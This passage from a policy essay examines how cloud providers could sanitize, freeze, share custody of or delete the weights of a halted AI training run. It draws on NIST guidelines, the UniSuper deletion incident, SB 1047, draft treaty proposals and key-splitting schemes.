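The next step is to make the data on the disks unrecoverable, which specialists call sanitization. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a July draft for the US standards agency NIST, describe three methods, called clear, purge and destroy:

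| Step | What the provider does | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | Removes them from the index | The data, until the system reuses the space |
| Delete replicas and backups | Removes the other copies it knows about | Forgotten snapshots and copies in a recovery period |
| Clear | Overwrites everything that ordinary commands can reach | Data in hidden areas of the disk |
| Purge | Uses special erase commands or destroys the encryption key, so that even a laboratory can't recover the data | Copies on other disks, or other copies of the key |
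| Destroy | Melts, burns or otherwise ruins the disk | Copies on other disks |

Hidden areas are a particular problem on flash drives, which have more physical space than the user can access. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical space and 900 GB accessible to the user. The drive may spread data across all of it, so overwriting the accessible part could leave up to 124 GB untouched, enough for 62 billion 16-bit weights. Repeated overwriting doesn't solve this. Some organisations used to overwrite disks as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection.

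Special erase commands usually work on a whole drive, and a drive in a data centre may hold several customers' files. If so, the provider can't wipe the drive when one customer leaves without destroying the others' data. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer sanitizing whole devices, but accept that erasing one customer's part is better than doing nothing. They conclude that destroying the encryption key, known as cryptographic erasure, may be the only viable way to purge cloud storage, because cloud customers can't reach the physical disks.

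NIST published the final version in September 2025. It replaces most of the technical detail on wiping disks with references to outside standards, mainly IEEE 2883, and expands the advice on cryptographic erasure. It keeps the three methods and the conclusion about cloud storage, according to a summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software. *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution* (Suhler, 2024) lists a separate IEEE project on sanitizing cloud storage, which suggests that the industry saw a gap there.

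### Destroying the key

Cryptographic erasure leaves the encrypted files where they are and destroys every copy of the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that it typically takes a fraction of a second. Overwriting a 14 TB checkpoint at a gigabyte per second would take about four hours, and the provider would have to repeat this for each replica. Destroying the key makes all the encrypted replicas and backups unreadable at once, including any the provider has forgotten.

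The encryption itself should hold. BitRaser reports that the final guidelines call for a security strength of at least 128 bits. A computer that tested a trillion 128-bit keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

Destroying the key does not remove weights that were stored on the disk unencrypted. Chandramouli and Hibbard rule out this method when the owner stored sensitive data before turning on encryption, unless someone wiped the disk in between. A developer that began encrypting its checkpoints in the third week of a run would therefore need another way to remove the first two weeks' files. Destroying the key also does not affect a copy of the model that an evaluation server has already loaded into memory.

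It also fails if another copy of the key survives. Key services often encrypt one key with a second, called a wrapping key. Destroying the wrapping key is enough if the first key exists only in wrapped form, but not if someone has a readable copy of it. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on the method when the owner has backed up its keys or left them with a third party, unless the owner is highly confident about how that party stored and managed them. A backup of the key protects a developer from accidentally losing a valuable model, but it also makes the model harder to erase.

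A developer can make later deletion much easier by giving each training run its own encryption key. The provider or customer could then erase one run without affecting the rest of the account.

### Proving that the files are gone

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that the erasing tool finished without errors. Validation means deciding whether the result is good enough, which also depends on whether someone chose the right method and applied it to all the data. For instance, someone could use a strong magnet on a flash drive as planned and still leave the data intact.

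They recommend a certificate for each device, listing its maker, model and serial number, the method and tool, and the person who checked the result. This works for a company disposing of a box of old disks, but a checkpoint in cloud storage may be spread over hundreds of disks that the customer can't identify, many of which will stay in use. In *Certificate of Sanitization in the Cloud*, a question on a Google Cloud forum in February 2024, a user whose customer wanted a NIST certificate said they had "hit a wall", though a single forum post is thin evidence.

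Cryptographic erasure simplifies the record, which can focus on where the key's copies were, who destroyed them and when. An independent auditor could compare this record with the key service's log. But no auditor can prove that nobody copied the weights or the key before the key was destroyed, so the customer still has to trust the provider to some extent, and a regulator has to trust them both.

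### What deletion can't reach

Deletion at one provider, like a freeze, does little to stop a customer that has a recent backup elsewhere, and it does nothing to stop a thief who already has the weights.

Legal demands may partly limit the use of stolen copies of very large models. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A thief who wanted to run a trillion-weight model for many users would probably need to rent machines, and the rental company could respond to a takedown request. Such requests wouldn't help much against a state with its own data centres, or against someone who only wants to run the model occasionally.

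The knowledge of how to train the model also survives deletion. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes such knowledge as scattered across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and notes that a person can pass some of it on in a short conversation. The paper identifies 44 ways to steal it. A developer that keeps its staff, code and data can train the model again. Retraining would take 60 days and $180 million in the earlier cost example, and would probably cost less in a few years as chips and training methods improve.

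Some of the model's abilities may also have spread to other models. Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, and those examples remain after the first model's weights are deleted. A regulator that wanted to remove a dangerous ability would have to look for these too.

### Orders and promises to delete

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models. Under a 2021 settlement, the photo storage company Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models it had developed using customers' pictures and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images collected through facial recognition and any models built from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. A similar order against an AI developer could therefore cover a copy held by its cloud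 provider.

These cases are a limited guide to halted training runs. The FTC acted because the companies had misused people's data, not because anyone might steal the models. The models also cost far less to train than a frontier model. A court might hesitate to order the destruction of $180 million of work when only a small part of the training data was illegal, particularly if the developer offered to pay damages or block certain outputs.

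Anthropic once had a rule that applied more directly to stranded weights. Version 2.2 of its policy allowed it to store a model only if the model was safely below certain danger thresholds or had the stronger safeguards those thresholds required. If Anthropic couldn't provide the safeguards immediately, it would first use temporary measures to reduce the risk, and would delete the weights only as a last resort.

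Anthropic changed its approach with Version 3.0 in February 2026. In the July 2026 version, it separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. It explains that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that stolen weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but it doesn't list deletion among the measures for achieving this.

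That is an argument against stopping development unilaterally. It has little force for a spare copy at a provider the developer no longer uses, because deleting that copy wouldn't slow the developer down. A developer could therefore promise to delete stranded copies even if it won't promise to delete its only copy.

### How Google deleted a pension fund's systems

The strongest argument for caution is the case of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund that lost a large part of its computing systems in May 2024 because of a mistake by Google. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), staff left one field blank when they used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper in early 2023. The tool then gave the private cloud a one-year term that nobody knew about, and the system automatically deleted the cloud when the year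 ended. UniSuper received no warning because Google's system sent notices only for deletions that customers had requested.

The outage began on May 2, and UniSuper fully recovered on May 15, according to TechSpot. The private cloud had covered two zones, separate sets of facilities meant to protect against a local failure, but this didn't protect it from a command that applied to both.

TechSpot reported that UniSuper lost access to its backups too, but Google Cloud said the backups in its separate storage service, in the same region, were unaffected and helped with the recovery, along with third-party backup software. Both accounts could be true if UniSuper couldn't reach the backups at first. A developer in the same position might lose the disks attached to its cluster but keep the checkpoints in object storage, provided the same command didn't delete both.

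Google Cloud called the incident isolated and said it had since retired the tool and checked every other private cloud of this type. It said its usual safeguards include "soft delete" (a period when customers can recover deleted files), advance notice and human approval. A provider should use all of these before it deletes a halted run.

Cryptographic erasure needs particular care because a mistaken command could make every copy of a checkpoint unreadable in under a second, including backups like those UniSuper recovered from. It is safer to disable the key first, which makes the files unreadable but lets the provider reverse the decision. The provider can then notify everyone with a claim to the checkpoint, wait a couple of weeks, and destroy the key if nobody objects. While the key is disabled, a thief who copies the files can't read them unless the thief already has the key or can get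 the key service to enable it again.

### When the risk justifies deletion

If the customer has a recent copy elsewhere and nobody needs the provider's copy as evidence, the provider should delete its own. The customer loses almost nothing, and there is one fewer copy to steal.

Deleting the only copy is much harder to justify. Suppose a dispute will last 90 days and the weights have a 1% chance per year of being stolen. The chance of a theft during the dispute is then about 0.25%, so deleting a checkpoint that cost $180 million would pay off only if a theft would cause more than $72 billion of damage on average. Hardly any half-finished commercial model would meet that threshold.

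A model that could help create a new biological weapon might meet it. Anthropic defines its threshold for such models by weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A disaster of that size would kill millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so deletion could be worthwhile even if only a few thefts in a hundred led to one. The result depends heavily on the 1% figure, which is a guess. It could be far too low for an unmonitored account that a hostile state has noticed, or too high for encrypted files whose key is disabled.

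The provider is badly placed to make this calculation alone. It may know nothing about the model's abilities, and under terms like AWS's it would owe the customer little or nothing for destroying its investment. It might also face bad publicity and legal trouble if someone stole the weights from its disks. A provider that considered only its own interests would tend to delete too readily, even when the files are the customer's only copy.

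## How could custody be shared or regulated?

A provider that considers only its own interests may delete a model too readily, and a customer that has lost access can do little about it. A law could set default rules for both. The provider and customer could also divide control over the files before training starts, so that neither can act alone. Four proposals for stopping AI training, published in 2024 and 2025, focus far more on stopping the machines than on handling the weights left on them.

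### What the proposals require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closest to becoming law. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", defined as stopping the training, the model and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. Operators of very large clusters would have had to be able to promptly shut down any machines a customer was using to train or run models.

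A shutdown in this sense only stops the computing. The bill had no rule on whether the provider must let the customer save a checkpoint first, or whether the provider should keep, return or delete the files afterward. A court could have settled these questions, because the bill let the state's Attorney General ask for an injunction or "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". Until a judge ruled, what happened to the weights would have depended on the contract.

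Stranded weights might also have fallen outside the bill's security duties. The bill required developers to protect the copies they controlled and to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of learning about it. A developer locked out of its account arguably no longer controls the copy on the provider's disks, and it can't see the logs that would reveal a theft. The bill didn't require the provider to guard the weights or report their loss. SB 53, which California passed a year later, focuses on published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to a summary from the California Legislature (2025).

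Two papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI, deal with international halts. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the measures governments would need, such as tracking chips, monitoring data centres and protecting weights from theft. They also want governments to be able to reverse a halt once AI is safe. Reversing one would be expensive if nobody had kept the checkpoints, but the paper has no rule on who should hold them.

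*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier cost example would pass that limit in about 11 hours. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An international technical body could ask for checkpoints and, if it saw worrying abilities, order a pause until it considered it safe to continue.

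Article IV of the draft, which covers training, sets no time limit for a pause and doesn't specify who keeps the checkpoints in the meantime. Inspectors would not be allowed to take data or storage devices out of the building, so the drafters may have assumed the checkpoints would stay where they were. The draft is much more specific about chips. Moving them would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and even a broken chip would need a certificate of destruction.

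The draft would also limit what a developer could do with a returned checkpoint. A model from before the treaty could receive at most 10²³ more training operations, which the example cluster would perform in about an hour. The limit would presumably also cover half-trained models, in which case the developer could run its checkpoint but not lawfully finish training it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes "model locking", the nearest thing to a custody system, as part of a "Compute Pause Button". Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and an oversight body would control the key. The developer could still train and test the model, but nobody could use the weights on unauthorised machines without the body's consent. A stricter version would require several parties to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

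Model locking is meant to control the release of trained models, but it could also control a checkpoint after a halt. It would still need modified chips, and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate of one to five years of research. They also describe chips that stop when they have used up a computing allowance, or disable themselves if someone tampers with them, but they don't mention saving a checkpoint first. If a disabled chip held the only key to the weights, the run would be lost.

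### Three ways to share control

None of these proposals compares ways to share control over a halted run's files. The three designs below, and the rule and test cases that follow, are original analysis, not existing law. In all three designs, the customer encrypts its checkpoints before they reach storage. The designs differ in who holds the key and who holds the files.

| | Customer-held key | Divided key | Neutral custodian |
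|---|---|---|---|
| Where the files are | With the provider | With the provider, which gives copies to the customer and the court | With the custodian |
| Who can run the model | The customer, once it has the files | Any two of the customer, the provider and the court | The key holder, once the custodian releases the files |
| Who can copy the encrypted files | The provider | All three | The custodian |
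| Who can block use of the model | The provider or the customer | Any two parties that refuse | The custodian or the key holder |
| Who can destroy the model | The provider, by deleting the files, or the customer, by destroying the key | Any two parties, by destroying their parts of the key | The custodian, by deleting the files, or the key holder, by destroying the key |
| If one party vanishes | Nobody can use the model without a spare key or copy | The other two can still open it | Nobody can use the model without a spare key or copy |

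The table covers only these copies of the files, and not any backup that the customer keeps elsewhere.

**A customer-held key** is the simplest design, and developers can use it today. After a halt, the provider has the encrypted files, and the customer has the key but no files to decrypt. This design works badly if the customer goes out of business, because the last engineer who knows where the key is may already have left. The customer could reduce this risk by leaving a sealed copy of the key with a bank or law firm, with instructions to release it only to the company or its administrator.

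**A divided key** gives one part, or share, each to the customer, the provider and a court (or an official whom the court appoints). The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7. The software picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line y = 7 + 5x. It then hands out three points on the line:

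- the customer gets the point at x = 1, where y is 12
- the provider gets the point at x = 2, where y is 17
- the court gets the point at x = 3, where y is 22

Any two parties can work out the line and find the key, which is the line's height at x = 0. For example, the customer and the court calculate the slope as (22 − 12) / 2 = 5 and the key as 12 − 5 = 7. One point isn't enough, because lines through it can cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

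Splitting a key into shares is mathematically reliable, but someone can still end up with the whole key. If the customer creates the key, it can keep a complete copy before handing out the shares. When two parties later combine their shares, either could keep the result. Protected hardware of the kind used in confidential computing could solve both problems. It would create and divide the key without revealing it to anyone. Later it would accept two shares, carry out an agreed task such as running a set of tests, and then erase the key.

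A two-of-three rule also lets the customer and the provider open the files together against the court's wishes. If a freeze has to bind both of them, the software can split the key into two halves that are both needed to open the files. The court gets one half, and the customer and the provider each get a copy of the other. Nobody can then open the files without the court, but the model is lost if the court loses its half.

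**A neutral custodian** would be a company or public body that doesn't compete with the customer and has no claim on the files. Software companies already do something similar with source-code escrow, in which an agent stores a program's code and releases it to users if the supplier fails. The custodian would need regular copies of the weights before any halt, since a blocked customer can't send them afterwards. At the prices in the cost example, daily copies during a 60-day run would cost about $76,000 in transfer fees.

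The custodian should receive only encrypted files, while the customer keeps the key or splits it among several parties. Otherwise one building would hold readable copies of many companies' models, making it a very attractive target. The contract should name a second custodian in case the first fails. If a custodian wrongly refuses to release the files, a court would have to order their release.

A custodian might also be able to leave the files where they are. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, so that nuclear material can stay in its owner's facility. A custodian could similarly disconnect and seal the disks that hold a checkpoint. Disconnecting them would matter more than sealing them, because a thief can copy files over a network without touching the disks.

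### What a custody rule would have to settle

A custody rule could work with any of these designs. It would apply from the moment the customer loses access, because the contracts compared earlier leave the biggest gap during a suspension.

The provider should let the customer's software save a last checkpoint before the machines stop. If it suspects an intruder, it can block all outgoing connections and still let the run write to storage. Twenty minutes would be enough even by the slow estimate given earlier, but that much machine time costs about $42,000, which is more than the value of the work a sudden stop typically destroys. The provider should therefore be free to skip this step in an emergency, for example if the model is attacking other systems. Protecting existing checkpoints is much more important.

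Before halting a training run over an unpaid bill, the provider should give the customer at least two weeks' notice, which is plenty of time to copy its files. If the provider suspects an attack, it may have to give notice as it halts the run. In either case, the notice should state the reason, list the files the provider has found and name someone with the authority to correct a mistake.

**Time limits.** The rule needs separate limits for freezing files and for deleting them. The freeze proposed earlier would let the provider withhold the files for up to two weeks without a judge's approval. A ban on deletion could last for 90 days after the customer loses access, unless the customer asks for deletion sooner and nobody else has a claim. A judge could also allow earlier deletion if a theft might be catastrophic. The draft treaty offers a precedent for emergency powers that expire. The head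 of its technical body could change the training limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

**Payment.** The provider should pay for storage at first and recover the money from the customer. It could keep the files until the customer pays for storing and moving them, about $1,600 for one month in the cost example, but it could not keep them until the customer pays the $90 million rent bill. If an authority wants the files kept longer than 90 days, it should pay for guarding them.

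**Security.** The files should be at least as well protected as they were before the halt. The provider would have to cancel old credentials, watch for unusual downloads and limit which of its own staff can reach the files. It should also have to report a theft to the customer within 72 hours. SB 1047 set the same period for developers, but after a halt the provider is more likely than the developer to notice a theft because it holds the files.

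The independent reviewer proposed earlier for freezes should also hear appeals over whether the halt was justified, and needs the power to order the files returned.

**Liability for a mistaken halt** is probably the hardest part to get right. A provider might never stop a run if it had to cover all of a customer's losses, but it could be careless if it owed nothing. SB 1047 would have fined a cluster operator up to $50,000 for a first violation of its duties, the price of renting the example cluster for 24 minutes.

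One compromise would be for the provider to refund the rent for the time the machines were unavailable. It would owe more only if it ignored clear evidence of a mistake or deleted the files. If a government ordered the halt, the government should pay. In the earlier example of 1,000 monitored runs, the test wrongly flagged 49 lawful ones. Refunding each of those customers for two weeks' rent on a cluster of this size would cost about $2 billion, compared with $147 million for one day's rent. Whoever has to pay would therefore have a strong reason to review each case quickly.

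### An unpaid bill

The insolvent developer in the earlier example owes its provider $90 million and has found a buyer willing to pay $100 million for the model. With a customer-held key, the administrator has the key and the provider has the files, so neither can complete a sale alone. They may spend months bargaining while the model loses value as competitors release better ones. If the administrator can't find the key, the model can't be sold.

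If the key is divided, the administrator takes over the customer's share and can open a copy of the files with the court's help, so the provider loses its bargaining position.

A custodian makes it easier to complete the sale before the provider and the lender settle their dispute. The buyer could pay the $100 million into a blocked account, and the custodian and the administrator would release the files and the key. The buyer could then resume training while the provider and the lender argued in court over the money. A judge could order the same exchange without a custodian, but the provider would have to cooperate.

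If a customer is only two weeks late with a payment, a customer-held key and a firm rule against deletion would be enough without these other arrangements.

### A sanctioned customer

If a government puts the developer on a sanctions list, and the provider can no longer legally deal with it, the provider can freeze weights encrypted with a key the developer holds by keeping the encrypted files. It must not send them to the developer, which could decrypt them and use the model. The developer could still destroy the key out of spite or to hide something.

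With a divided key, it matters which country's court holds the third share. If an American provider and an American court hold two of the three shares, they can open a foreign developer's model without the developer's consent. The developer would have good reason to refuse this arrangement from the start. It might accept a court in a third country, but the government imposing the sanctions might not.

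A custodian abroad has the same problem. If the sanctions don't bind the custodian, it could lawfully return the files to the customer, so the government might forbid the provider to use it. The provider also might not be allowed to send the files abroad once the customer has been sanctioned. For a sanctioned customer, the best arrangement is probably to leave the encrypted files with the provider, under the kind of storage licence described earlier. The customer would keep the key until the government lifts the sanctions or permits a sale.

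### A suspected breach of a safety duty

In the third case, a regulator suspects that a developer skipped a required safety test and orders the provider to stop the run. The regulator then wants to run its own test on the model. If only the developer holds the key, the regulator needs the developer's help. A developer that did run the required test and has no other copy of the model will probably cooperate, because passing the regulator's test is the quickest way to resume its run. A developer that skipped the test might destroy the key and continue from a backup.

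The divided key works better here if the court's half is always required. The regulator would ask the court for permission, and the court and the provider could then open the files for testing without the developer. The regulator shouldn't hold the court's half, because it would then be both accuser and judge. Protected hardware could run the tests and release only the results, so that neither the regulator nor the provider would see the weights.

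A neutral custodian could run the tests too, if it had the right machines. The 2 TB of 16-bit weights in the earlier example would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips, and the custodian would need a few more to work comfortably. That cluster would be tiny by the standards of AI training, but it would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 such chips outside monitored facilities, so the treaty would also require international supervision of the custodian.

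### Objections

Providers could object that they rent out computers and shouldn't have to guard a customer's dangerous model. Heim and colleagues answer a broader version of this objection by pointing to other companies that help enforce the law. Banks have to check their customers' identities and stop illegal payments, and airlines have to refuse some passengers. A custody rule would require less than this, and it could protect providers that followed it from lawsuits.

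Such a rule could also apply to very few companies. SB 1047 covered only clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit.

Providers have a better argument about unpaid bills. If they can't withhold the files, they may demand larger deposits. Big developers could afford these more easily than start-ups, so the rule might make it harder for small companies to train large models.

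Developers could object that every additional key holder or custodian is another target for thieves and governments. A thief who steals one share learns nothing about the key, but a government that can pressure both the provider and the court can get two shares, and splitting the key doesn't protect against that. A developer that doesn't trust the government would be better off holding the whole key, even though that would make it harder to clear its name quickly.

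Regulators may dislike the deadlines, even though a judge could extend them. They may also worry that developers will move their training to countries with no such rule. Heim and colleagues consider such moves a serious problem for any oversight of cloud providers, and argue that oversight would have to be multilateral to succeed.

Customer-held keys worry regulators for a different reason, since a developer could destroy the evidence in under a second. The law could make that an offence, with a penalty large enough to deter developers. For the most serious violations, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for repeat violations. For the $180 million run in the cost example, the maximum penalties would be $18 million and $54 million. Either sum might still be less than a developer expected to earn from a model it wasn't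 allowed to train.

The developer's own backups are the hardest problem for a regulator. The regulator can require a sworn list of every copy and compare it with the halted provider's transfer records. Those records might show that 14 TB left the provider's systems on a given date, but not how many times someone has copied the files since.
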